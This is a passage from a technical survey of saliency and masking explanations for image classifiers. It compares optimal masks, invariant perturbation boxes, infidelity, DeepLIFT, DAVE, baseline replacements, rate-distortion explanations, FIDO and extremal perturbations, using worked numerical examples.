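at x₁ = π/5, about 0.63, and x₂ = 1. The score is 1, and its derivatives are 10 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Setting the first feature to zero leaves the score at exactly 1. Keeping only the first feature gives 0. The sine makes the score rise and fall steeply but never moves it by more than 0.01, so the feature with ten times the gradient is neither sufficient nor necessary. Multiplying by the input does not help, as it gives 6.3 for the first feature and 1 for the second.

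The derivative does not show how far a feature can move before the predicted class changes. In *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018) measured how far each feature can move without changing that class. They started from the adversarial example, which is the smallest change to an input that alters its class, and looked for the opposite, the largest set of changes that leaves the class the same.

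Their set is a box. Feature i may fall by up to uᵢ and rise by up to vᵢ, and the predicted class must stay the same at every point in the box, including the corners, where all the features move at once. The best box has the largest total width, Σ (uᵢ + vᵢ). A feature counts as important if its interval is narrow, because it has little room to move, and as unimportant if its interval is wide.

For the two small functions, suppose that the class holds as long as the score is at least 0.5, and that features can only fall from 1. The best box for AND lets each feature fall by 0.29. The best box for OR lets one feature fall to 0 and the other to 0.5. Like the preservation mask, the box treats one of the two OR features as dispensable, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Unlike the mask, it covers every combination of values inside the intervals and guarantees only the class, so the OR score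 can fall to 0.5.

Checking every point of a box is impossible for a deep network, so Hara and colleagues replaced each class score with its linear approximation and allowed no element to move by more than 0.1. The predicted class's lead over each rival then limits how far the intervals can widen. Widening an interval in the harmful direction reduces this lead at a rate given by the difference between the two classes' gradients. With a single rival, the best solution starts with the features whose intervals can be widened with the least reduction in the lead, which again ranks the features by a gradient. For OR, whose gradient is zero, both features would come out as unimportant in the linear version.

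Ikeno and Hara (2018), in *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization*, pointed out that the linear version can violate its own definition, since the classifier's actual prediction may change inside the box. They replaced the approximation with 32 random points sampled from the box at each step, and added a penalty whenever another class scored higher than the predicted one.

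Both papers tested their maps on the same 200 animal photographs with VGG16, an older ImageNet network, by turning the lowest-scoring pixels grey. With half the pixels grey, few labels changed for the linear version and almost none for the sampled one. Because this tests preservation, the results show that a map of tolerances can also serve as a fairly good preservation mask, at least for the label.

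It is weaker evidence that the sampled boxes meet the definition. With 150,528 input elements, a random point lies far from the worst corner. If all the elements have equal, independent effects on a linear score, the worst change in the score is 672 times the typical random change. The sampled method probably measures how much random noise each element tolerates. That may be more useful, but it does not establish the guarantee in the definition.

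### Additive scores and infidelity

An additive explanation assigns each feature a share of the score, and we predict the effect of removing several features by adding up their shares. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error of such predictions. Let I be a random change that we subtract from the input, and let φ be the explanation, with one number per feature. Its infidelity is

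E[(Σ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where E is the average over the random changes. The sum is the predicted drop in the score, and the inner bracket is the actual drop.

This closely resembles the squared objective for masks. If each random change removes part of the input with a mask m, then I = x ⊙ (1 − m) and x − I = x ⊙ m. The actual drop is then f(x) − f(x ⊙ m), which is the quantity the mask objective squares.

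The difference is in what we are free to choose. For an optimal multiplier, we choose m to make the drop small. For infidelity, chance supplies many masks, most of which may change the score a great deal, and we choose φ to predict each drop. Nothing in the formula favours a small φ or one between 0 and 1. The optimum is

φ = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))],

which is the formula for a linear regression without a constant term. It requires the random changes to vary enough to tell the features apart.

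The two answers differ greatly in the earlier linear example, where the contributions are 4, 2, 1 and −1. Minimizing infidelity recovers all four contributions exactly, as long as the removals vary enough, while the best mask was (1, 0.875, 0, 0). The contributions are in the units of the score, so they can be negative and they double if the score doubles. The mask values are fractions of the input to keep, and they stay the same when the score doubles, provided that λ grows to match.

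For OR and AND, no list of contributions is exact. In OR, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so each should contribute 0, but removing both lowers the score by 1. The best compromise depends on which removals we average over. Yeh and colleagues showed that several familiar attributions are optimal for particular choices. Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the gradient, and complete removals of one feature at a time give occlusion. A certain weighting of all the subsets gives the Shapley value, which is the increase in the score when a feature joins the input, averaged over all the orders in which features can join.

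| Contribution of each feature at (1, 1) | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest infidelity, all three removals equally likely | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The score to be shared out is 1 for both OR and AND, but gradient times input and occlusion each give values that add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND. The Shapley values add up to 1 but are the same for both functions, a weakness they share with the combined mask. Only the equal weighting gives nonzero values for both functions that also differ between them, and these add up to 2/3 for OR and 4/3 for AND.

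Infidelity thus depends on the choice of removals much as a mask depends on the choice of budget. For images, Yeh and colleagues also tried removing random squares, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

A single run of the classifier can test a preservation mask but not a contribution of 1/3, because no single removal has to change the score by 1/3, and none does in the OR example. However, the full list of contributions gives a prediction for every removal, while a mask gives a prediction for only one.

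### DeepLIFT's multipliers are slopes

The word "multiplier" has another meaning in this field. The DeepLIFT method, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares the input with a reference input, such as an image of zeros. It divides the difference in the output among the input elements, so that their contributions add up to the whole difference. The multiplier of an element is its contribution divided by its own difference from the reference:

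multiplier = contribution / (value − reference value).

DeepLIFT's multiplier is a slope measured over a finite distance, whereas a derivative is a slope over an infinitely small one. As with derivatives, the multiplier through several layers is found by multiplying the layers' multipliers along each path and adding the products. As the reference approaches the input, the multiplier for a single nonlinear step approaches the derivative.

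Measuring the change over a finite distance solves the OR problem. One of the paper's examples is a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off once the sum reaches 1. At (1, 1) its gradient is zero, and removing one input doesn't change the output. But the output is 1 higher than at the reference (0, 0), and DeepLIFT gives each input a multiplier of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.5.

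A score that equals the smaller of its two inputs behaves like AND. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the whole score to the smaller input. At (1, 0.8), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 0.8, although removing either lowers the score to 0. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative effects separately and gives each input 0.4.

None of these numbers should be used as the mask m in x ⊙ m. For the earlier score 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 0.9), the DeepLIFT multipliers are 3 and 1 whatever the reference. Using them as a mask would triple the first element and raise the score from 1.2 to 1.8. Each multiplier is meant to be applied to its own element's difference from the reference.

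### DAVE's product with the input

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that ends by multiplying the input element by element with an array of the same size, so its last formula looks just like masking. The method is designed for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and mix information between them. The mixing weights, called attention, depend on the image. If we hold them fixed for a given image, the mixing step is linear.

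Wróbel and colleagues write each layer's output as L(x) applied to x, plus a constant, where L(x) is a linear map that depends on the input. By the product rule, the layer's derivative is the sum of L(x) itself and a term that describes how L(x) changes with the input. DAVE keeps L(x) and discards the other term.

The Swish activation function shows the effect. It multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1, which is the sigmoid of that same input. At an input of −1, the gate is 0.269, and multiplying it by the input gives the output, −0.269. The full derivative is only 0.072, because the change in the gate cancels most of the direct effect, so derivative times input gives −0.072. Across a whole network, the retained weights multiplied by the input likewise add up to the logit, apart from constants.

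These weights are noisy and contain grid patterns from the patches. To suppress both, DAVE computes the weights for 50 copies of the image altered with flips, small rotations and shifts, and added noise. It then realigns each set of weights with the original image, averages the sets and multiplies the average by the image.

DAVE's map is closest to an additive score. In masking, the classifier scores x ⊙ m as a new picture, whereas DAVE uses the product as the finished map and does not feed it back to the classifier. DAVE's weights can be negative or larger than 1, and the method does not keep them small or test whether the highlighted part is sufficient. Wróbel and colleagues also note that the linear map is "not a local sensitivity descriptor", so DAVE's map is not a gradient map either.

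Discarding the second part of the derivative can deny credit to an input that the score depends on, as AND shows. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂ with x₁ as the gate and x₂ as the signal passing through it. With the gate held fixed, the retained weights at (1, 1) are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₂ gets all the credit, although removing x₁ would also reduce the score to 0. Averaging over noisy copies does not change this. The map could likewise omit a region that matters only because it directs the network's attention elsewhere.

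## What takes the place of removed input

A classifier needs a number for every input element, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another, and the masked score depends on the replacement. In f(x ⊙ m), the replacement is zero. The color that zero represents depends on how the images are encoded, and the optimal mask changes with the encoding.

### Zero is also a colour

No mask value can change a pixel that is already zero, so any penalty on the mask's size, however small, pushes that pixel's mask value to 0. The optimal mask leaves out every such pixel, including those that the classifier depends on.

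Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness x, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the classifier measures darkness as f(x) = 1 − x. A black pixel scores 1 because it is black. But the masked score is 1 − m · 0 = 1 for every m. The squared change is always 0, so only the size penalty affects the choice of m, and the best mask value is 0.

The same picture can also be stored as darkness instead of brightness, x′ = 1 − x. The classifier becomes f = x′, and the black pixel has the value 1 and still scores 1. The masked score is now m, so the objective is (1 − m)² + λm, which is smallest at m = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the best mask value is 0.95. The mask now keeps the pixel almost entirely, even though the classifier and the picture are the same as before.

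Each answer is correct for its own comparison. In the first encoding, removal replaces black with black, which changes nothing. In the second, it replaces black with white, which lowers the score from 1 to 0. A viewer who sees only the mask cannot tell which comparison produced it.

Other methods that compare an input with a reference also give no importance to features that match the reference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes this problem for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference image to the input and multiplies the total by the difference between the two. With a black reference, the method does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. The article also gives the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If the reference is zero, a blood sugar level of zero gets no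 importance, even though it would be fatal.

### Shifted digits

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, produced a similar contradiction with two real networks. They trained the first, which has three layers of 1,024 neurons, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A neuron in its first layer computes w · x + b for an image x, where w holds the neuron's weights and b is a constant. If every image shifts by c, changing b to b − w · c keeps the neuron's value the same. They used this correction to make a second network for images shifted by −1, whose pixel values run from −1 to 0. Both networks make the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy.

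The two gradient maps were identical. Gradient times input gave two different maps, because it multiplies the same gradient by different pixel values. Integrated gradients also gave different maps when the reference was all zeros, but not when it was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the dataset.

The black reference worked only because the shift was uniform. When Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of checkered boxes to every image and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same, the boxes appeared in the integrated-gradients maps for every reference they tried. Since the boxes had no effect on the predictions, they could not have been evidence for them.

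The experiment did not include optimised masks, but we can work out what would happen to them. MNIST digits are white on black. For the first network, black is zero, so multiplying by zero erases the white strokes and leaves the background unchanged. For the second network, white is zero, so multiplying by zero turns the background white and leaves the strokes unchanged. The optimal mask for the second network must therefore leave out every fully white pixel of the digit.

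The remedy is to state the replacement explicitly, as Dabkowski and Gal do with their alternative image. If we call the replacement r, the classifier receives the blend

m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r.

Multiplying the input x by a mask m is the special case r = 0 of the blend mx + (1 − m)r. If we shift both x and r by c, the blend also shifts by c, because the weights m and 1 − m add to 1, and the corrected network returns the same score. The same is true if we switch the encoding from brightness to darkness. The mask therefore doesn't depend on the encoding if we define r as a colour and re-encode it along with the picture. This would also have worked for the checkered boxes, since that shift turns black into the boxes themselves.

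The blind spot remains, however, for any pixel that has the same value as its replacement. Its mask value has no effect on the classifier's input, so the penalty removes it. The choice of r determines which pixels are affected.

### What each replacement asks

When r is a flat colour, the mask shows which pixels can keep the score high against a plain background of that colour. Photographs seldom contain flat patches with mask-shaped edges, so the classifier has had little training on such images. The colour can also be evidence for a class. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave classifiers images consisting only of the replacement, and for most replacements the model confidently predicted a class. A mask on such a background may have to keep extra pixels to outweigh that evidence.

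If a blurred copy of the picture replaces the removed input, the mask shows which regions have to be sharp. Blurring removes texture and fine edges but leaves colours and the rough layout, so it hardly changes a clear sky. If the classifier uses the blue of the sky to recognise an aeroplane, the mask can drop the sky with almost no effect on the score. Black pixels have the same problem, but here it affects the smooth parts of the image. The mixture of sharp and blurred patches is also unusual, although a photograph with an out-of-focus background looks somewhat like it.

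When random noise replaces the removed pixels, the explanation identifies which pixels keep the score steady on average, whatever values the others take. A flat colour leaves pixels that already have that colour unchanged. A random value seldom equals the pixel it replaces, so averaging over many draws mostly avoids this problem. The pictures are even less natural than with a flat colour, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values and independent noise destroys that similarity.

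Replacing a pixel with noise is also different from adding noise to it, as the earlier score 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 0.9) shows. Suppose the mask may keep only one feature. If the other is set to zero, the best mask keeps the second feature, because removing it changes the score more. If a random number between 0 and 1 is added to the other instead, the best mask keeps the first feature, because the average squared change is 3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. Picard and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models, using a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the score. The best ranking comes from gradient times input when pixels are set to zero, and from the gradient when noise is added.

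The fourth option is to have a generative model fill the gap with content that fits the kept pixels. The mask then shows which pixels are enough to keep the score when the rest of the image is plausible. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* lists common replacements and marks only this one as staying within the training data.

When a generator replaces the removed input, the mask can also mark the absence of a signal as important. The same paper masked frequencies in recorded notes for a classifier of musical instruments and used a trained network to fill in the hidden frequencies. Many nearly silent frequencies came out as important, apparently because the classifier uses their absence as evidence. If zero were the replacement, hiding these frequencies would barely change the input, so the mask would drop them.

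Even for one input and one model, changing the replacement can change what the mask explains. Another experiment in the paper used a network that estimates radio signal strength across a city from a map and scattered measurements. One building was missing from the map, but the network still predicted the building's shadow. To find out why, the researchers filled hidden measurements with estimates from a second network, which uses only the map and the transmitters as input and tends to overestimate the signal. The mask then kept measurements from inside the shadow, which darken the estimate. When the researchers filled only 2.5% of the hidden measurements this way and set the rest to zero, the mask also kept bright measurements just in front of the building, which prevent the network from predicting a building that is too large. The second mask therefore explains where the shadow stops, in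 addition to why there is one.

### The rate-distortion explanation

Macdonald and colleagues made the replacement part of the definition. They choose a probability distribution 𝒱 over whole images and draw a random image n from it. For a set S of kept pixels, the altered image y equals x on S and n everywhere else. The distortion of S is half the expected squared change in the score:

D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²].

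The rate is the number of kept pixels, |S|. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest rate that keeps the distortion within a limit ε:

R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }.

The distortion splits into two parts:

D(S) = ½ (f(x) − E[f(y)])² + ½ Var[f(y)].

The first part is small if the average score over all fills is close to the original. The second is small if the score barely varies from one fill to the next. With a single fixed replacement, the second part is always zero, so a mask can match the score by a coincidence that would not hold with a different replacement.

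In the linear example, with contributions 4, 2, 1 and −1 and a score of 6, keeping A and B and replacing C and D with zeros reproduces the score exactly, but only because the contributions of C and D happen to cancel. If every feature is either 0 or 1, and all four are 1 in the input, each hidden feature can instead be filled with 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability.

| Kept | Average score | Variance | Distortion |
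|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A, B | 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A | 5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| None | 3 | 5.5 | 7.25 |

Keeping A and B still gives the right score on average, but C and D now make it vary. Only the full set has no distortion, so R(0) is 4. If we allow a distortion of 0.25, two features are enough, and no set of three does better.

These figures assume that the fill draws C and D independently. If C and D are always equal in real data and the fill keeps them equal, they cancel in every draw. Keeping A and B then causes no distortion, and R(0) falls from 4 to 2. The function and the input have not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the distribution.

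Finding the smallest set is intractable in general, so Macdonald and colleagues minimise the soft objective given earlier, D(m) + λ Σ mᵢ, using the random image n as the replacement in the blend. This version also resolves the contradiction in the one-pixel example. If the replacement is uniformly distributed between black and white, the distortion is (1 − m)²/6 whether the pixel stores brightness or darkness. With λ = 0.1, the best mask value is 0.7 in both encodings.

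In their experiments, the fill is a normal distribution fitted to the training images. To avoid drawing thousands of samples, they pass its mean and variance through the network layer by layer, treating the values in each layer as normally distributed. One variant ignores correlations between pixels, and another keeps the 30 strongest patterns of correlation. The two gave similar maps on MNIST. Their maps differed more on a colour photograph of a dog from the STL-10 dataset, where the variant with correlations picked out finer details in the face. The choice of distribution may not be the only cause, because the first variant also ignores correlations between neurons inside the network.

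Macdonald and colleagues also estimated the rate-distortion function. They started from random images, restored the pixels in the order each method ranked them, and measured how quickly the score returned to its original value. On both datasets their method reduced the distortion fastest when few pixels were restored, although on STL-10 it was not the best for every number of restored pixels. Since the method optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, this result mainly shows that the optimisation works, and it cannot show that the chosen distribution is right.

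This kind of fill ignores the kept pixels. When C and D always match in the data, keeping A, B and C has a distortion of 0.25, which is worse than keeping only A and B, because the random value for D may not match the kept value of C. Similarly, a masked photograph could show half a dog's face next to random colours.

### FIDO's learned probabilities and generated infill

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) proposed FIDO, a method that uses a generative model to fill in the removed pixels based on the kept ones. They used sampling to estimate the classifier's average output over all plausible completions.

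A generator requires a mask that marks each pixel as either present or missing, but a soft mask can leave a pixel at half strength. FIDO therefore learns the probability of keeping each pixel. At each step it draws a batch of binary masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps with the generator, and runs the classifier on the results. It then adjusts the probabilities to raise the log-odds of the class, log p − log(1 − p), while keeping as few pixels as possible. The final map shows these probabilities. FIDO's objective is signed, like Opti-CAM's, so its masks are preservation masks but not optimal multipliers in the squared sense.

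Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six kinds of infill on a ResNet classifier and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They scored the maps with Dabkowski and Gal's metric, which is based on their test of the enlarged rectangle around the kept region. The metric is the logarithm of the rectangle's share of the image minus the logarithm of the class probability, and it counts any share below 5% as 5%. A lower score is better. The localisation error is the share of images in which the rectangle does not match a box that people drew around the object.

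| Infill or comparison | Crop metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Contextual Attention GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| Centred box, half the image | 0.414 | 46.9% |
| Whole image | 1.029 | 59.7% |

The variational autoencoder and the Contextual Attention GAN are both neural networks trained to complete images, and the GAN's completions are more convincing. On the crop metric, the GAN's lead over the mean colour is 0.857, which means the typical ratio of area to probability is about 2.4 times smaller. But a fixed central box, which uses no information about the classifier, beats the five infills other than the GAN. Good completions alone do not explain the ranking by localisation error either, since a simple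 local average has the lowest error of the six infills and the GAN has the highest. Chang and colleagues argue that human boxes are a poor test here, because a map of a few decisive pixels need not cover the object. That is reasonable, and it means the case for the GAN depends mostly on the crop metric.

A further experiment on 1,000 images separated the effect of the learned probabilities from that of the GAN. With blur, Fong and Vedaldi's soft masks scored 1.097 on the crop metric and FIDO scored 0.763. Using the GAN with soft masks requires a threshold to decide which pixels count as missing, and the score ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on that threshold. FIDO with the GAN scored −0.092, so both the learned probabilities and the GAN seem to matter.

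### What the generator contributes

A generator has learned what usually appears together in photographs, and this knowledge can affect the map. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we delete the snow, the generator fills the gap with snow again, based on the rest of the picture. If we delete the dog, it may add even more snow. This makes the evidence that the classifier uses very hard to remove.

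Preservation masks have a related problem. Suppose a classifier relies on snow to recognize huskies, and a mask keeps only the husky while the generator fills in snow around it. The score stays high and the map shows only the dog, as a user would hope. A grey background would have lowered the score and exposed the classifier's reliance on snow.

The objection holds even if the generator is perfect. Suppose the classifier is f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the dataset. If the mask keeps only x₂, a perfect generator infers x₁ from it and restores the score, so keeping x₂ works as well as keeping x₁, even though the classifier ignores x₂. If independent random values replace the removed input instead, only keeping x₁ preserves the score. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* mentions a wider debate over whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true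 to the data", and in this example the two aims lead to different masks.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that FIDO can only be as good as its generator, and they expect it to improve as generators do. Better generators should leave fewer visible flaws for the classifier to react to, but they would also be better at inferring x₁ from x₂, which would make this part of the problem worse.

For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, Chang and colleagues found that FIDO highlighted parts of the net around it. They suggest that the classifier uses the net as context. If so, the generator did not hide the classifier's reliance on the background. But FIDO may also have kept the net because it helps the generator draw a fish. Running the classifier on the same kept pixels with a plain fill would help tell these explanations apart, since a plain fill cannot draw a fish.

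The argument for generators is that the alternatives produce images unlike any the classifier was trained on. Picard and colleagues tested 11 replacements. They used the strength of the logits to measure how much information each one removed, and the distance to the nearest training image inside the network to measure how unnatural the results were. None of the existing replacements did well on both. The problem is worst when most of the image is replaced, as with a small preservation mask. In a test that starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, about 80% of the score came from images far from the training data.

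They then designed a separate replacement for each network by searching for an image that makes the inputs to the network's final layer zero and has the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. It gave a better balance than the other replacements they tested. It also does not depend on the picture, so it cannot put back the snow removed from behind a husky. However, the search only makes the image neutral as a whole, so a patch of it beside part of a real photograph could still affect the score.

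## The size of the mask and the ranking of pixels

A mask that keeps the whole image has zero squared change, so the definition needs another way to determine how much to keep. Users of saliency maps also expect a ranking, in which brighter pixels matter more. A mask of one size selects pixels without ranking them, and solving the problem again at another size can give a selection that is inconsistent with the same ranking.

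### A penalty or a fixed size

The penalised form from the definition adds λ Σ mᵢ to the squared change. The constrained form instead sets a budget k in advance and looks for the smallest change within it:

minimise (f(x) − f(x ⊙ m))² subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ k.

In both forms every mᵢ lies between 0 and 1. We can work out the best mask for any λ in the earlier linear example, where the contributions are 4, 2, 1 and −1 and the score is 6.

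| Penalty weight λ | Best mask (A, B, C, D) | Size | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.875, 0, 0) | 1.875 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 8 to 16 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| 32 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 16 |
| 48 or more | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 36 |

Each mask in the table also solves the constrained problem whose budget equals the mask's size. The two forms therefore give the same masks here, but a budget of 1.5 is easier to interpret than a weight of 4.

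The same λ can give masks of very different sizes, because it sets how much each added unit of mask must reduce the squared change in score. Suppose a second image also scores 6, but from twelve features that contribute 0.5 each. With λ at 1, its best mask has size 10, against 1.875 for the original example, and still leaves a squared change of 1. λ also has to match the scale of the scores, so the same value does not carry over between models. If another classifier's contributions were a tenth as large, the best mask at λ = 1 would be empty.

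Some mask sizes cannot be obtained with any penalty weight λ. For the AND score x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the best mask with a budget of 1 keeps both features at half strength and scores 0.25. No λ produces this mask, because the penalised optimum has a size of at least 1.63 when λ is below about 0.54 and is empty when λ is above that. A small mask recovers so little of an AND score per unit of size that either a larger mask or no mask always gives a lower penalised objective.

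Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, made a similar complaint about Fong and Vedaldi's penalised objective, which adds the class score, the mask's size and its smoothness. These quantities have no common unit, so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) also lists the need to balance four such settings as a drawback.

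One can also adjust the weight for each image. *Extremal Contours* (2025), whose masks are regions bounded by a smooth curve, scales the area weight automatically to find the smallest region that still preserves the network's internal description of the image. This avoids tuning by hand, but the scaling rule then has to define how much loss is acceptable. The paper also tries a fixed target area, penalising the mask's deviation from it. Smaller regions lost some of the evidence that larger ones preserved.

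### Extremal perturbations

Fong and colleagues fix the area in advance. For a fraction a of an image with n pixels, their mask solves

mₐ = the smooth mask with Σ mᵢ = a·n that gives the highest target-class score.

The score is the logit, and the replacement is a blurred copy of the image, with more blur where the mask value is lower. Neighbouring mask values cannot differ too sharply. The method builds each mask from a coarser one by giving each pixel the largest nearby value, after reducing those values according to their distance from the pixel. A fully kept pixel stays at 1, whereas ordinary averaging would lower its value.

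Gradient methods need soft masks, and a soft mask can have the right sum without selecting any pixels. With four pixels and a target area of one half, for example, a mask of 0.5 everywhere has the required sum of 2. Fong and colleagues therefore enforce the area by sorting the mask values from lowest to highest and comparing them with those of a perfect selection, here 0, 0, 1, 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. It is 0.22 for the mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1), whose sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and 1 for the uniform mask. Minimising the penalty pushes the mask towards binary values as well as the right size.

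This penalty needs its own weight, which starts at 300 and doubles twice during 1,600 optimisation steps. Unlike λ in the penalised form, which determines the size of the mask, this weight only enforces a size the user has already chosen, so its exact value should hardly matter once it is large enough.

To choose the size, Fong and colleagues set a target score f₀, usually the score of the original image, and find the smallest area whose best mask reaches it:

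a* = min { a : the score with mₐ is at least f₀ }.

They call the result an extremal perturbation. If a smaller mask could reach f₀, the best mask of that smaller area would reach it too, and a* would not be the minimum. One extremal mask therefore shows that no smaller mask in the smooth family can reach f₀, at least when blur is the replacement. A penalised optimum similarly implies that any smaller mask must have a larger squared change, but the user does not choose the score at which the masks are compared.

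The inference assumes that the search has found the best mask at every area. But Fong and colleagues tried six areas (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and optimised each mask with a gradient method that can miss the best one. If a* comes out as 20%, the search failed to reach the target at 10%, but a mask of 12% or a better mask of 10% might still reach it.

Extremal perturbations also maximise the score, whereas the squared objective penalises changes to it. For a size of exactly 3 in the linear example, maximising gives (1, 1, 1, 0), as the signed objective did earlier, while the squared objective gives a mask such as (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps half of the evidence against the class and leaves the score at 6. On a photograph of a porcupine, the best mask that kept about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than the whole picture.

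The two aims again select the same mask at the target, which is the original score, if masks can be shrunk continuously. If a mask overshoots that score, a slightly smaller one still reaches it. The smallest mask that reaches the score must therefore match it exactly, so it is also the smallest mask with zero squared change. But with only six nearly binary sizes to choose from, the smallest that reaches the score will usually overshoot it.

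Fong and colleagues applied the same idea to channels, the separate feature maps inside a network. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels in a layer of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, were enough to reach the original class score.

### Frank-Wolfe and the rate-constrained problem

*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* solves the constrained form and measures change with the rate-distortion objective. Fixing the size has a practical advantage over fixing the permitted change, because any weighted average of two masks within the size budget is also within the budget. The same need not be true of masks that stay within a permitted change.

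An ordinary gradient step can break the budget. One remedy, projected gradient descent, takes the step anyway and then moves to the nearest permitted mask. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956, never leaves the permitted set. Each of its steps has three parts:

1. Compute how the squared change responds to a small increase in each mask entry.
2. Build a binary mask v that keeps the k entries whose increase would lower the change fastest. If fewer than k entries would lower it, keep only those.
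3. Move part of the way from the current mask to v, using m + η(v − m) with a step size η between 0 and 1.

In the linear example with zero as the replacement, the slopes at the empty mask are −48, −24, −12 and 12. With k = 1, v keeps only A, and repeated steps lead to (1, 0, 0, 0), the best mask of that size. With k = 2, v keeps A and B, and one full step reduces the squared change to zero. A real network's squared change is not convex, so the algorithm may stop at a mask that is only locally best.

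The algorithm ran for up to 2,000 steps on MNIST digits, but on the example shown the masks looked the same after 50 steps as after 200. The experiments also illustrate how little a user can tell about a mask's size from the penalty weight before solving the problem. The penalised masks most resembled constrained ones with k = 100 on MNIST, where an image has 784 values, and k = 2,000 on STL-10, where an image has 150,528. These values of k are about 13% and 1.3% of the input, respectively.

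### Best masks need not be nested

Masks of increasing size are nested if each one keeps every pixel that the smaller ones keep. We can use nested masks to rank the pixels by the size of the smallest mask that keeps each one. In the linear example, the best mask of size 1 keeps A and the best mask of size 2 keeps A and B, so A ranks first and B second.

A score with alternatives can break this pattern. Let

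f = the larger of 0.6 x_A and x_B x_C,

with all three features equal to 1 and zero as the replacement. A could be a weak cue that works alone, while B and C are strong evidence only together. The full score is 1.

| Features kept | Score | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| B or C alone | 0 | 1 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 |

The best mask of size 1 keeps pixel A, but the best mask of size 2 drops A and keeps B and C, so no ranking of the pixels can give the best mask at both sizes. This remains true with soft mask values, and when the mask is chosen to maximise the score rather than preserve it.

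If mask values must be 0 or 1, the best masks of different sizes under the squared objective can fail to be nested, even for a linear score. Suppose four features contribute 5, 4, 4 and −5, so the score is 8. The best single feature is the one that contributes 5, but the best pair is the two that contribute 4, because they add up to exactly 8. Maximising the score would keep the 5 and add a 4, which gives nested masks.

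Masks for trained networks seem to come closer to nesting than the masks in these examples. In the Frank-Wolfe experiments, larger budgets mostly added pixels and changed little in what the smaller masks already kept. On an STL-10 picture of a monkey, small masks kept parts of the face and body, and larger ones covered more of the body and the tail. Fong and colleagues found that, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the mask grew towards the extremal area. This is weaker evidence of nesting, because scores can rise steadily without it, as in the example with A, B and C, where the best score rises from 0.6 to 1 while the mask discards A.

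### Combining masks into one ranking

One simple way to rank pixels is to solve the problem at several sizes and add up the masks, so that pixels selected at many sizes score highest. Fong and colleagues needed a ranking for the pointing game, which tests whether the brightest point of a map lies on the right object. A nearly binary mask has no single brightest point, so they summed masks of four areas and blurred the total. On PASCAL VOC photographs with the VGG16 network, the resulting map scored 88.0%, compared with 76.3% for the gradient map and 69.6% for always pointing at the centre. With ResNet50 it scored 88.9%, slightly behind two older methods. The test measures agreement with objects, so it doesn't show whether the map ranks pixels correctly by their importance to the classifier.

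*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* also averages masks over several budgets and checks the result with Macdonald and colleagues' test, which starts from a random image and restores the original pixels in ranked order. On MNIST, each single-budget mask had a low squared change near its own budget and did worse elsewhere, while the averaged map was close to the best of them at every size. On STL-10, the averaged map beat the penalised map throughout. The largest budget in the average was 50,000 values, about a third of the input, and the squared change stopped falling steadily once more than roughly a third was restored.

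If the masks are not nested, averaging may give no ranking. In the three-feature example, the mask of size 1 contains A and the mask of size 2 contains B and C, so all three get an average of one half.

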